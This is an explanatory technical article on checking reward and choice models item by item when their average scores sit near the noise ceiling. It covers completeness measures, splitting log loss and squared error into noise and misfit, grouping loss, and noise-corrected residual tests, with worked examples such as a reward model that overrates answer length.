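# Item-level checks on reward models that score near the noise ceiling

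## Reward models, repeated choices and the noise ceiling

A reward model is a statistical model of choice. It assigns each option a person could pick a number, called the reward or value, and turns the difference between two rewards into a probability that the person picks one option over the other. Economists and psychologists fit such models to choices between gambles and usually call the numbers utilities. AI developers fit reward models to people's judgments of which of two chatbot answers is better, then train the chatbot to produce answers with a high reward.

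People do not always give the same answer when they face the same choice twice, so no model can predict every choice. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach given this variation. Some models come close to it, but they can still make large errors on a few choices because the score is an average over many. To find such an error, a researcher has to compare the model's predicted probabilities for particular choices with how often people actually choose each option.

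### From values to choice probabilities

An item is one choice problem, such as a pair of gambles or two answers to the same prompt. A repeat is one further answer to that item, from the same person or another. For item $i$, $n$ is the number of repeats and $f$ is the repeat frequency, the share of those $n$ answers in which people chose a given option. The true choice frequency $p$ is the value $f$ would settle on if the repeats went on forever. The model's predicted probability for the same option is $q$. Researchers can observe $n$ and $f$ and compute $q$, but they never observe $p$.

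Most reward models obtain $q$ from the logistic rule. If the options are A and B, with rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability of choosing A is

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Psychologists associate it with R. Duncan Luce, whose 1959 choice axiom holds that the odds of choosing A over B do not depend on which other options are available.

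Suppose A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. The rule turns this difference of 1 into $q = 0.73$. If people answer the item 20 times and choose A 14 times, $f$ is 0.70. The three-point gap is not evidence against the model, because a gap that small could easily occur by chance with 20 answers.

The rule also links the predictions for different pairs. If we add an option C with a reward of 0, the model must predict that people choose B over C 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. If people actually choose A over C only 60% of the time, no set of three rewards can reproduce all three frequencies, however much data we collect, because the model has only two independent reward differences to fit them with.

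### Why answers to the same item differ

The variation has been known since 1969, when the psychologist Amos Tversky showed people 10 pairs of gambles 20 times each, with decoy questions in between. *Stochastic choice and preferences* recounts that a large fraction of them gave different answers to the same question.

Forgetting does not fully explain why people answer the same question differently. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) describes a 2017 experiment in which 71% of subjects changed their answers when some questions were repeated several times in a row, even though they knew about the repeats. Agranov and Ortoleva are among the economists who think that people sometimes randomize on purpose. Others put more weight on noise in the mental process of choosing. In 2024, Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn controlled the order of trials in two experiments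 to test whether changing context caused the inconsistency. They found strong evidence that order did not affect how consistent the choices were, which points to internal noise.

Answers vary most when the options are close in value. *Stochastic heuristics for decisions under risk and uncertainty* describes this as a regularity across many tasks, and one that the usual choice rules assume. Under the logistic rule, for example, $q$ is 0.5 when the rewards are equal and moves toward 0 or 1 as the difference between them grows. In an experiment reported in *Experience and rationality under risk*, subjects were given a second chance to choose between options they had found nearly equal, and they made the same choice 70.8% of the time. Reversal rates of up to a third are common in that literature.

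Repeats can come from one person answering many times or from many people answering once, and $f$ means something different in each case. If one person picks A in 60% of 50 attempts, that person is inconsistent. If 60% of 50 people pick A, each of them might be consistent but disagree with others. A model that makes one prediction for everybody treats both cases the same. A study's design often determines which kind of repeat is available. The brain-imaging study *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) never showed a participant the same stimulus twice, so its noise ceiling had to come from comparisons between participants.

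### The noise ceiling and completeness

Neuroscientists use the noise ceiling to judge models of brain activity. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* defines it as an estimate of the performance that the true, data-generating model would achieve. For a choice item with $p = 0.7$, the true model predicts 0.7, but if it has to name one answer, it is wrong 30% of the time. The same paper adds that the data cannot reject a model whose score is not significantly below the ceiling. That applies to a test of the overall score, whereas a test of particular items uses the same answers differently and can give a different result.

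A ceiling alone does not show how much of the possible improvement a model has made. For that, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, introduced a measure they call completeness:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{baseline error} - \text{model error}}{\text{baseline error} - \text{best achievable error}}$$

The baseline is a naive rule such as guessing at random. A model that does no better than the baseline scores 0, and a model that removes all the removable error scores 1. The idea goes back to an earlier version of the paper, *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017), which noted that the same accuracy would be remarkable for predicting stock prices but dismal for predicting the movements of planets.

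The paper's 2021 manuscript gives an example with four equally common kinds of case, for which a model predicts probabilities of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. In the first scenario, those are the true frequencies. In the second, the true frequencies are 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1. The model's average squared error on single answers is 0.125 in both scenarios, because a prediction of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 whichever answer occurs. No model could do better in the first scenario, but in the second, a model using the same information could reduce the error to 0.045. Relative to a baseline that always predicts 0.5, completeness is 100% in the first scenario and about 61% in the second.

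In the manuscript, Fudenberg and colleagues then applied the measure to three problems from experimental economics. The first was how much people think a lottery is worth. They used an existing data set in which 179 students in Zurich stated the sure amount they considered equal in value to each of 50 two-outcome lotteries. They compared cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and treat gains and losses differently, with a baseline that used the lottery's average payout.

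The second problem concerned which of three moves people make the first time they play a simultaneous game against an opponent. The Poisson cognitive hierarchy model assumes that players differ in how many steps of reasoning they take. The data contained 23,137 moves from 486 games, and the researchers looked separately at three overlapping sets of games.

For the third, people typed strings of eight heads and tails meant to look like flips of a fair coin. The task was to predict the eighth flip from the first seven, using a model by economists Matthew Rabin and Dimitri Vayanos in which people expect streaks to reverse.

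| Prediction task | Baseline error | Model error | Best achievable error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a lottery | 103.81 | 68.43 | 65.58 | 92% |
| Move, in games where no move is always worse than another | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Move, in games where the model's moves forgo a much larger joint payoff | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 68% |
| Move, in games with one clearly best move against a random opponent | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
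| Eighth coin flip | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

Errors for lotteries and coin flips are mean squared errors, and errors for games are the share of moves predicted wrongly. Hardly any of prospect theory's error can be removed using the information in the lottery, even though the error looks large. The coin-flip model's error is only 0.0008 lower than that of guessing, which is about 0.3% of the improvement that perfect prediction would give but 14% of the best achievable improvement.

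Fudenberg and colleagues estimated the best achievable error with a lookup table, which stores the average answer to each item (or the most common answer, for games) in nine tenths of the data and predicts the remaining tenth, with each tenth held out in turn. This works only with many answers per item. They had on average 179 per lottery, 50 per game and 164 per opening sequence of flips. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, an earlier draft by Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), reports how the table did on smaller samples. With a tenth of the lottery data, its error rose from 65.58 to 69.47, above the 67.38 that the draft reported for prospect theory on the full data. A ceiling estimated from too few repeats can therefore be lower than a model's actual performance.

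Some researchers instead estimate upper and lower bounds on the ceiling. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026), the researchers calculated the upper bound by predicting each participant's rankings from the average ranking of everyone who saw the same faces. This overestimates the ceiling because the average includes the participant's own answers. For the lower bound, they left that participant out of the average, which underestimates the ceiling.

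When no choices are repeated, Liang (2025) suggests in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that a flexible machine-learning algorithm can stand in for the best predictor. If the algorithm predicts less accurately than the best predictor would, the simpler model looks more complete than it is.

A model can also achieve high completeness because it is flexible. Liang cites a restrictiveness score of 0.28 for a popular version of prospect theory on two-outcome lotteries, on a scale where 0 means a model can mimic any pattern of answers and 1 means it mimics random patterns no better than the baseline. A good fit to these lotteries is therefore only modest evidence that people distort probabilities the way the theory describes. To address the same concern, Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, took parameter values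 from earlier literature and fitted nothing to the data at hand. Prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it had when fitted.

### What a ceiling depends on

A noise ceiling is specific to a set of features, a population, a collection of items and a score. Changing any of these changes the ceiling, even if the model stays the same.

The noise ceiling depends on a model's features because it is the best possible performance with the information the model receives. In the coin-flip problem, a predictor that knows only the number of heads in the first seven flips can achieve at most 59% of the improvement available from the full sequence. A model that used this count perfectly would be at the ceiling for that feature but would miss the remaining 41%, which depends on the order of the flips. Information about the person also lowers the best achievable error. Fudenberg and colleagues sorted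 subjects into three groups by their answers to five lotteries and predicted each group separately on the other lotteries. This reduced the best achievable error from 65.58 for the undivided sample to 55.45.

In *Machine Learning for Evaluating and Improving Theories* (2020), Fudenberg and Liang reported 91% for prospect theory on the lotteries with only gains, close to the figure for all 50 lotteries. The cognitive hierarchy model reached 76% on a smaller set of 86 games, between its figures for the other sets. These percentages depend on the items as well as the theory.

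A ceiling estimated on Zurich students may not hold for other populations, and it also depends on whether the model describes one typical person or a varied group. Einsiedler shows that the same spread of parameter values can mean uncertainty about a single representative agent or real differences among many agents. If it means uncertainty about one agent, the score measures how far predictions lie from the best single prediction. If it means differences among agents, the score compares the predicted distribution of answers with the observed one, and the baseline and the ceiling change accordingly.

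The choice of score can hide this kind of error. On an item with $p = 0.7$, a model with $q = 0.51$ and a model with $q = 0.99$ both reach the ceiling of 70% accuracy, the share of answers a model gets right when it always names the more probable option. Log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer that occurred, separates them. The best possible log loss on this item is 0.61 (using natural logarithms). The model with $q = 0.51$ gets 0.69, and the overconfident one gets 1.39.

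The noise ceiling also depends on whether the target is a single answer or an average of several. A perfect model, with $q = p = 0.7$, has an expected squared error of 0.21 against single answers but only 0.0105 against the frequency in 20 independent answers, because averaging removes most of the noise. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) finds the same contrast in brain recordings, where the ceiling for averaged responses depends on the number of trials but the ceiling for a single trial, to a first approximation, does not.

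### Why there is no true reward to check against

The most direct test of a reward model would compare its rewards with the true ones. A researcher can do this with simulated choosers, because the true rewards are written into the simulation, but people's true rewards are not available for comparison.

Different rewards can fit the same choices. Rewards of 7 and 6 give the same $q$ as rewards of 2 and 1, because the logistic rule uses only the difference between them. The size of that difference also depends on the rule. If people choose A 70% of the time, the logistic rule implies a reward difference of 0.85. The probit rule, which replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve, implies 0.52. The choices on one item give no reason to treat either figure as the true difference.

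Choice theorists have long defined preference by how often a person chooses one option over another. *CurmElo*, a paper on ranking by forced choices, uses the economists Block and Marschak's convention that a person prefers $a$ to $b$, or is indifferent, if they choose $a$ at least half the time. Utility then represents these preferences numerically, without implying that the chosen option benefits the person. Similarly, a reward model that matched every choice frequency would be a correct model of choices but could still be a poor guide to what benefits people.

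The check therefore has to compare probabilities. The model is wrong about an item if $q$, its predicted probability that A is chosen, differs from the true probability $p$, and the only evidence about $p$ is the observed frequency $f$. That evidence is weak when there are few repeats. If A is chosen in 14 of 20 independent answers, a standard 95% interval for $p$ runs from about 0.48 to 0.85.

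## How an average near the ceiling can hide large errors

A model's average score reflects both how much people's answers vary and how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. For log loss and squared error, the score separates exactly into these two parts. This separation limits how much error a good score can hide, but it does not show which items have the error.

### Splitting a score into noise and lack of fit

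Take one item on which people choose A with probability $p$ and the model predicts $q$. The log loss is $-\ln q$ when they choose A and $-\ln(1-q)$ when they choose B, so its expected value is

$$-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

Adding and subtracting $p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$ turns this into $H(p)+D(p\,\|\,q)$, where

$$H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the answer, which measures how unpredictable it is. It is 0 when everyone always gives the same answer and reaches its maximum of 0.693 at $p=0.5$. $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $p$ to $q$. It is 0 when $q=p$ and positive otherwise. Averaged over items,

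$$\text{expected log loss}=\text{average of }H(p)+\text{average of }D(p\,\|\,q)$$

No model can change the entropy, so the average entropy is the noise ceiling, which for a loss is the lowest value any model could reach. The average divergence measures the model's lack of fit.

Squared error works the same way. Its expected value on one item is $p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2$, which simplifies to $p(1-p)+(p-q)^2$. Averaged over items,

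$$\text{expected squared error}=\text{average of }p(1-p)+\text{average of }(p-q)^2$$

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) proves a general version for every proper score, meaning any score on which a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probability.

The examples below treat $p$ as known, although in practice researchers have to estimate it from a limited number of repeats.

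### Fifty bad items in a thousand

Suppose a reward model predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer, and we test it on 1,000 pairs. On 950 of them, $p=q=0.9$. The other 50 pairs differ only in length. People split evenly on these, so $p=0.5$, but the model predicts that they choose the longer answer with probability 0.9. Under the logistic rule, the model's reward difference on these pairs is 2.2, while a difference of 0 would have matched people's choices.

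| Items | $p$ | $q$ | Entropy | Divergence | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 ordinary pairs | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 |
| 50 length pairs | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.693 | 0.511 | 1.204 |
| Average of all 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.9 | 0.343 | 0.026 | 0.369 |

Guessing with a coin flip, which means predicting 0.5 every time, has a log loss of 0.693. The model's completeness is therefore

$$\frac{0.693-0.369}{0.693-0.343}\approx 93\%$$

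With squared error, the model looks slightly better. Its error is 0.106, compared with 0.098 at the ceiling and 0.25 for the baseline, which gives a completeness of 95%.

Accuracy is exactly at the ceiling. The model correctly predicts people's choices on 90% of the ordinary pairs and 50% of the length pairs, or 88% overall. A perfect model would do no better, because any guess is right half the time when people split evenly. The overall calibration gap is only 0.02, since the model always predicts 0.9 and people choose that option 88% of the time. But the predicted probabilities are off by 0.4 on the length pairs, which make up 5% of the items and account for all the lack of fit.

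Real data can show a similar contrast. *S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) tested models on a task in which people choose repeatedly between two options with uncertain payoffs. Two of the models had log losses of 0.408 and 0.409, close to the 0.400 of a reference model fitted to other people's choices. But people picked the less familiar option 10 percentage points more often when they had more choices left, while the predictions of the eight models in this comparison changed by −0.5 to 2.6 points. The test had only six participants.

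### Errors that cancel

In the length example, a careful analyst might still notice the calibration gap of 0.02, but other errors leave no gap. Suppose a model predicts $q=0.7$ for a group of items, and that $p$ is 0.9 on half of them and 0.5 on the other half. People choose the option 70% of the time on average, so the model is perfectly calibrated on the group, but it is wrong by 0.2 on every item.

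*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives a medical example. A calibrated model assigns a 60% cancer risk to a group of people, and 60% of them have cancer. The group could still be made up of one half in which everyone has cancer and another half in which only 20% do.

To measure what calibration misses, let $c$ be the average of $p$ over all items with the same prediction $q$. The lack of fit in squared error then has two parts:

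$$\text{average of }(p-q)^2=\text{average of }(q-c)^2+\text{average of }(p-c)^2$$

The average of $(q-c)^2$ is the calibration loss. The average of $(p-c)^2$ is the grouping loss, which arises when a model gives the same prediction to items with different choice frequencies. In the cancellation example the calibration loss is 0 and the grouping loss is 0.04. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) credits Murphy and Winkler with observing in 1977 that a forecast can have no calibration loss and still be wrong in this way.

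Grouping loss also accounts for most of the lack of fit in the length example. There $c$ is 0.88, so the calibration loss is 0.0004 out of a total lack of fit of 0.008. Lowering every prediction from 0.9 to 0.88 would make the model perfectly calibrated but remove only 5% of that total. As Charpentier and Fernandes Machado explain, recalibration cannot reduce grouping loss, because it gives items with the same original prediction the same new one. To reduce it, the model has to give those items different predictions.

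### What each score can reveal

The table below adds a third case, an underconfident model that predicts 0.6 on items where $p=0.9$. A correlation requires predictions that vary, so we swap the labels A and B on half the items of each kind, which turns a prediction of 0.9 for one option into 0.1 for the other. Each cell gives the model's score, then the best possible score.

| Measure | Length error on 5% of items | Cancelling errors | Timid model |
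|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88% / 88% | 70% / 70% | 90% / 90% |
| Correlation of $q$ with $p$ | 0.97 / 1 | 0.71 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Log loss | 0.369 / 0.343 | 0.611 / 0.509 | 0.551 / 0.325 |
| Calibration gap | 0.02 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.30 / 0 |

Accuracy is at the ceiling in all three cases because the model never favors the option that fewer people choose. If people had chosen the longer answer only 10% of the time, accuracy would have been 86% against a ceiling of 90%.

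Cancelling errors lower the correlation, but the timid model's error does not, because stretching or shifting all the predictions leaves the correlation unchanged. The meteorologist Allan Murphy's skill score, as given in the documentation of the forecasting software climpred, accounts for both changes. It starts with the squared correlation and subtracts one penalty for forecasts that vary too much or too little, and another for forecasts that are too high or too low on average. When we compare $q$ with $p$, the timid model has a correlation of 1 but a skill score of 0.44.

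The wrong model can even have the higher correlation. Birnbaum (1973), in *The Devil Rides Again*, constructed error-free job ratings by adding the effects of two cues. A model that multiplied the cues had a correlation of 0.998 with the ratings, while a model that added them had a correlation of 0.933. The additive model did worse because it used the cues' face values, which were not linearly related to the ratings. Birnbaum recommended testing the deviations from a model's predictions, and warned that a suitable choice of items can make a seriously defective model look good.

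Log loss is the only measure in the table that is worse than its best value in all three cases, but a researcher needs a separate estimate of the ceiling to see this. In the cancellation example, the log loss is 0.611, and a perfect model would score the same if every item had $p=0.7$. A researcher who calculated the noise from the model's predictions, assuming they were right, would find nothing wrong. Even with a good estimate of the ceiling, the average log loss does not show which items have errors.

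Log loss is also very sensitive to extreme predictions. Jev, one of the models in Hou's benchmark, gives probabilities rounded to two decimals. On five of nine sets of human choices, it gave zero probability to something a person chose, which made its log loss infinite.

Calibration error compares the average prediction with the observed frequency among items with similar predictions, so it detects the timid model but misses errors that cancel. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) rescaled the probabilities of a language model that judges how two sentences are related. The model's calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average distance from the frequencies of 100 human answers per item fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. This calibration error treated the majority answer as correct, so a model that matched the human frequencies exactly would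 have an error of 0.25.

### When the average gives warning

A group of bad items lowers the average more when it makes up a larger share of the items or has larger errors. The next table varies both, with $q=0.9$ for every item and $p=0.9$ for items outside the group. Completeness again uses log loss and the coin-flip baseline.

| Share of bad items | True frequency 0.7 | True frequency 0.5 | True frequency 0.1 |
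|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 98.6% | 95.2% |
| 5% | 97.8% | 92.7% | 76.1% |
| 20% | 90.1% | 65.3% | 4.5% |

Completeness stays above 95% even if the model predicts the reverse of people's preferences on 1% of the items. Suppose a researcher investigates any model with completeness below 90%. An error of 0.2 would lead to an investigation only if it affected about 20% of the items. An error of 0.4 would have to affect about 7%, and a full reversal about 2%.

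A good average does limit how many items can have large errors. If the excess squared error is $E$, at most a share $E/d^2$ of the items can be wrong by $d$ or more. In the length example $E$ is 0.008, so at most 5% of the items can be wrong by 0.4 or more, and at most 1.25% by 0.8 or more. The 50 length pairs are therefore the most errors of their size possible at this score.

### The same score on a different mix of items

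Another model, tested on the same 1,000 pairs, is wrong by 0.062 on every pair, too high on a random half and too low on the rest. It has the same log loss (0.369) and completeness (93%) as the model that overrates length. A fine-grained calibration check would favor the model that overrates length, whose gap is 0.02, compared with 0.062 for the other model.

Suppose length pairs rise from 5% to 50% of the items, while people's choices and both models' predictions for each kind of pair stay the same.

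| | 5% length pairs | 50% length pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Best achievable log loss | 0.343 | 0.509 |
| Log loss, model that overrates length | 0.369 | 0.765 |
| Log loss, model with scattered errors | 0.369 | 0.526 |
| Completeness, model that overrates length | 93% | −39% |
| Completeness, model with scattered errors | 93% | 91% |

The model that overrates length now fits worse than a coin flip. Its lack of fit is the share of length pairs times 0.511, so it grows tenfold, from 0.026 to 0.255. Completeness falls to 0 when length pairs make up about 42% of the items. The other model's scattered errors are unrelated to length, so changing the share of length pairs does not give them extra weight. Accuracy still does not distinguish the models, since both score 70%, the new ceiling.

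Training a chatbot with a reward model can cause this kind of shift. If the reward model overrates length, training will favor longer answers, and the reward model will more often compare answers where length matters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during training a reward model scores only answers from the current chatbot, so its accuracy on a benchmark with different answers may be misleading. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on prompts close to those used in training predicted which reward model would produce a better chatbot much more reliably than accuracy on the public benchmark RewardBench2 did. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) found in a synthetic setting that reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different chatbot performance.

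The mix of items has mattered in economists' predictions of how people value lotteries. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) fitted models to some groups of subjects, tested them on others, and divided each error by an estimate of the lowest achievable error. The middle 90% of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for a random forest, a flexible machine-learning method. Within most groups, however, the machine-learning methods had predicted slightly better. When all the groups saw the same lotteries, every method transferred about equally well, which suggests that the change of lotteries caused most of the gap between methods.

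Researchers can also change the mix deliberately to find a model's weak points. Liang describes a project with Fudenberg on a model that assumes players respond as if their opponent moved at random. The model predicted existing laboratory data very well. Fudenberg and Liang then trained an algorithm to predict where the model would fail, used it to generate new games where it predicted failure, and had people play them. The model predicted the players' moves poorly, even though the moves followed a consistent pattern.

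Requiring calibration within many groups of items, as well as overall, can guard against a change in the mix of items. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives conditions under which this limits a model's error on a new mix. In the length example, calibrating the length pairs separately would move their prediction from 0.9 to 0.5 and remove the error.

Another approach is to judge a model by its worst group. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) develops a training method that minimizes the worst average loss over all subpopulations of a given size. But noise can make a group's loss high even when the model's predictions are good. The length pairs are the worst 5% for both models in our comparison, but the model with scattered errors has a log loss of 0.701 on them, of which 0.693 is noise.

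### When the average is the right measure

If the mix of items will not change and every item matters equally, the average is the right measure, because the expected loss on a new item is the average loss wherever the errors are. Someone who will keep predicting choices from a mix with 5% length pairs has no reason to prefer the model with scattered errors. Correcting the length error completely would improve the log loss by only 0.026 per choice, which may not be worth the effort of finding the error.

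Liang draws a similar conclusion from several studies in which economic models were nearly as accurate as flexible algorithms. In Liang's view, these results suggest that the models miss no important regularities in the problems studied, but success on one set of lotteries or games may not carry over to another. Prospect theory's 92% completeness on the 50 Zurich lotteries is good evidence of how well it would predict similar people's valuations of those lotteries, but much weaker evidence of how well it would predict valuations of a kind of lottery that was rare or absent among the 50.

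## Telling misfit from sampling noise, item by item and group by group

Even on an item where a model is exactly right, $f$ usually differs from $q$, because the number of answers is finite. An item-level check therefore has to establish which differences are too large or too consistent to be sampling noise. It runs in this order:

1. Set aside items that played no part in fitting the model.
2. Collect several answers to each item and calculate $f$.
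3. Subtract the prediction to get the residual, $f-q$.
4. Divide the residual by the standard error it would have if the model were right.
5. Plot $f$ against $q$, with one point per item.
6. Test the items one at a time.
7. Combine the residuals of items that share a feature, and test each such group, or stratum.

The items have to be new to the model because fitting pulls $q$ toward the answers in the training data. A flexible enough model could reproduce those answers exactly, including their noise, and leave no residuals.

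Step 4 gives the standardized residual:

$$z=\frac{f-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}}$$

If the model is right, $z$ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and with enough answers it falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. For the item on which 14 of 20 people chose A and the model predicted 0.73, $z$ is −0.3. For a pair of chatbot answers that differ only in length, where the model predicts 0.9 and 20 people split evenly, $z$ is −6.0. The denominator uses $q$ instead of $f$ because it should be the standard deviation $f$ would have if the model were right. Using $f$ would also mean dividing by zero whenever everyone agreed.

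On the plot, a correct model's points scatter around the diagonal. With 20 answers per item, about 95% of the points should lie within 0.22 of the line at $q=0.5$ and within 0.13 at $q=0.9$. Coloring the points by a feature helps reveal a group that sits on one side of the line. The length pairs would form a cloud about 0.4 below it.

### Pure error and lack of fit

The check adapts an old method from regression. When an experiment has several measurements at the same setting, statisticians split the squared error of a fitted line into two parts. Pure error is the spread of the repeated measurements around their own average, and lack of fit is the distance from that average to the line.

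The same split works for choices if we write each answer $y_j$ as 1 for option A and 0 for option B. For the $n$ answers to one item,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-q)^2=n f(1-f)+n(f-q)^2$$

In the example with 14 of 20 answers, the total of 4.218 is 4.2 of pure error plus 0.018 of lack of fit. No model that gives the item a single probability can reduce the pure error.

The second term still contains noise, because the residual itself has two parts:

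$$f-q=(f-p)+(p-q)$$

Even when $p=q$, the lack-of-fit term $n(f-q)^2$ has an expected value of $q(1-q)$. In ordinary regression the noise variance is unknown, so the usual test estimates it from the pure error. With binary answers, the model's prediction $q$ implies a variance of $q(1-q)$, and dividing the lack-of-fit term by it gives $z^2$.

### Testing all the items at once

Adding up $z^2$ over items gives the Pearson statistic:

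$$X^2=\sum_i\frac{n_i(f_i-q_i)^2}{q_i(1-q_i)}$$

The main alternative is the deviance, which is twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $f$ to $q$, weighted by the number of answers and summed over items:

$$G^2=2\sum_i n_i\left[f_i\ln\frac{f_i}{q_i}+(1-f_i)\ln\frac{1-f_i}{1-q_i}\right]$$

SAS's *The PROBIT Procedure*, part of a statistical software manual, gives general versions of both. If the model is right, each statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution. For binary answers, the degrees of freedom equal the number of items minus the number of parameters fitted to them, or just the number of items if they were held out. A large value is evidence that the model is wrong, but it does not show where.

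Both tests need enough answers per item, a condition that SAS's *The LOGISTIC Procedure* calls sufficient replication. With one answer per item and $q=0.5$, the deviance is 1.39 whichever answer occurs. Over 100 such items it is always 139, above the 1% critical value of 136, so the test always rejects the model, even if it is correct. At $q=0.9$, the expected deviance of a single answer is only 0.65, and the test becomes too lenient. The Pearson statistic has the correct expected value for any $n$, but it varies too much when predictions are extreme. With one answer at $q=0.9$, its variance is 7.1 instead of 2.

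Researchers who study perception often run into this problem because they ask a few observers to make many repeated yes-or-no judgments. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, in *Goodness-of-fit Tests for Categorical Models of Psychological Processes*, trace some failures of the deviance test to very small expected counts. Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function*, recommend simulation instead of the chi-square distribution. For each item, the researcher draws $n$ simulated answers with probability $q$, calculates the statistic for the whole set, and repeats this several thousand times. The p-value is the share of simulated values at least as large as the observed one. Other tests build the reference distribution from human votes instead of the model's probabilities.

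When no item has repeats, a common choice is the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which groups answers by predicted probability and compares predictions with outcomes in each group. It tests calibration, so it misses errors that cancel out among items with similar predictions.

### Subtracting the noise from squared error

A significance test shows whether a model misfits, but not by how much. The average of $(f-q)^2$ overstates the lack of fit because its expected value on one item is

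$$(p-q)^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

The last term is the sampling noise, and the answers themselves provide an estimate of it. The expected value of $f(1-f)$ is $p(1-p)(n-1)/n$, so $f(1-f)/(n-1)$ equals the noise term on average. Subtracting it leaves the corrected squared error,

$$(f-q)^2-\frac{f(1-f)}{n-1}$$

whose expected value is exactly $(p-q)^2$ for any $n$ of at least 2.

In the example with 1,000 pairs, of which 50 differ only in length, the true lack of fit was 0.008. With five answers per pair, the average of $(f-q)^2$ would be about 0.028, and 71% of that would be noise. The correction brings the average back to 0.008 in expectation. The corrected value for a single item can be negative, as it is for the item with 14 of 20 answers, which gets −0.010. Replacing negative values with zero would bias the average upward again, so they have to stay in it.

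Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, derive this correction for a different purpose. They asked language models the same question 100 times to measure how often each model answered correctly, then tested various methods of predicting that rate. The correction depends only on the observed answers, so it lowers every method's score by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. It is therefore unnecessary for deciding which of two reward models fits the same answers better, but necessary for measuring how much error remains.

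Estimates of calibration loss, one part of a score, are also biased when they come from a finite set of forecasts. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) notes that corrections reduce this bias but do not eliminate it.

### The same correction when the model is noisy

Noise can also come from the model. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) tested Jev, which also appeared in Hou's benchmark. Jev takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option. Identical calls to Jev often return different probabilities.

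The researchers tested whether Jev satisfies Luce's choice axiom, under which adding an option leaves the odds between two existing options unchanged. For each text, such as a customer's banking query, they measured the log odds between the correct label and the most probable wrong label, then measured them again with a third option in the list. The change, $\Delta L$, would rarely be exactly zero even if the axiom held, because both measurements are noisy.

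To remove the noise, they ran every option list twice. If $d_2$ is the difference between the two runs with two options and $d_3$ the difference with three, their statistic is

$$(\Delta L)^2-\frac{d_2^2+d_3^2}{2}$$

Each difference contains the noise of two runs, so its expected square is twice the noise variance of one run. Half the sum therefore matches the noise in $(\Delta L)^2$. On simulated data with no real shift, the statistic averaged zero, whereas subtracting the absolute size of the noise from the absolute size of the shift gave a positive result on average.

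On the two main data sets, the typical systematic shift was 0.20 to 0.52, depending on the added option, compared with run-to-run noise of 0.15 to 0.17. A shift of 0.3 would move a probability of 0.70 to about 0.63 or 0.76. Even an unrelated news topic that received at most 0.1% of the probability shifted the odds by 0.20 to 0.23. This shift is so close to the noise level that a comparison that didn't correct for noise would have exaggerated it considerably.

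A check of human choices also needs a careful measurement of $q$. If identical calls give different predictions, the variation adds to the residuals and can look like misfit. Rajput and colleagues recommend averaging over repeated calls and both orders of the options.

### Why entropy-based ceilings come out too low

A noise ceiling for log loss requires an estimate of the average entropy, $H(p)$. Estimating it with $H(f)$ gives too low a value on average. For example, three answers to an evenly split item are unanimous a quarter of the time, which makes the estimated entropy zero. The average estimate for such an item is 0.48, below the true entropy of 0.69.

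With $K$ possible answers and $n$ repeats, the bias is roughly $-(K-1)/(2n)$ in natural-log units. For two options and 20 repeats, the formula gives −0.025, which is nearly as large as the total misfit of the model that overrates length. The exact calculation for that example puts the estimated ceiling at 0.315 instead of 0.343. The model then appears to be 0.054 from the ceiling instead of 0.026, and 86% complete instead of 93%. A perfect model would appear to be only 92% complete.

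The problem is much worse with more labels and fewer answers. In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) simulated items with seven equally common labels and three answers each. The true entropy was 2.8 bits, and the uncorrected estimate was 1.5 bits too low. A standard correction reduced the shortfall to 1.1 bits, and a more elaborate method designed for small samples reduced it to 0.8 bits.

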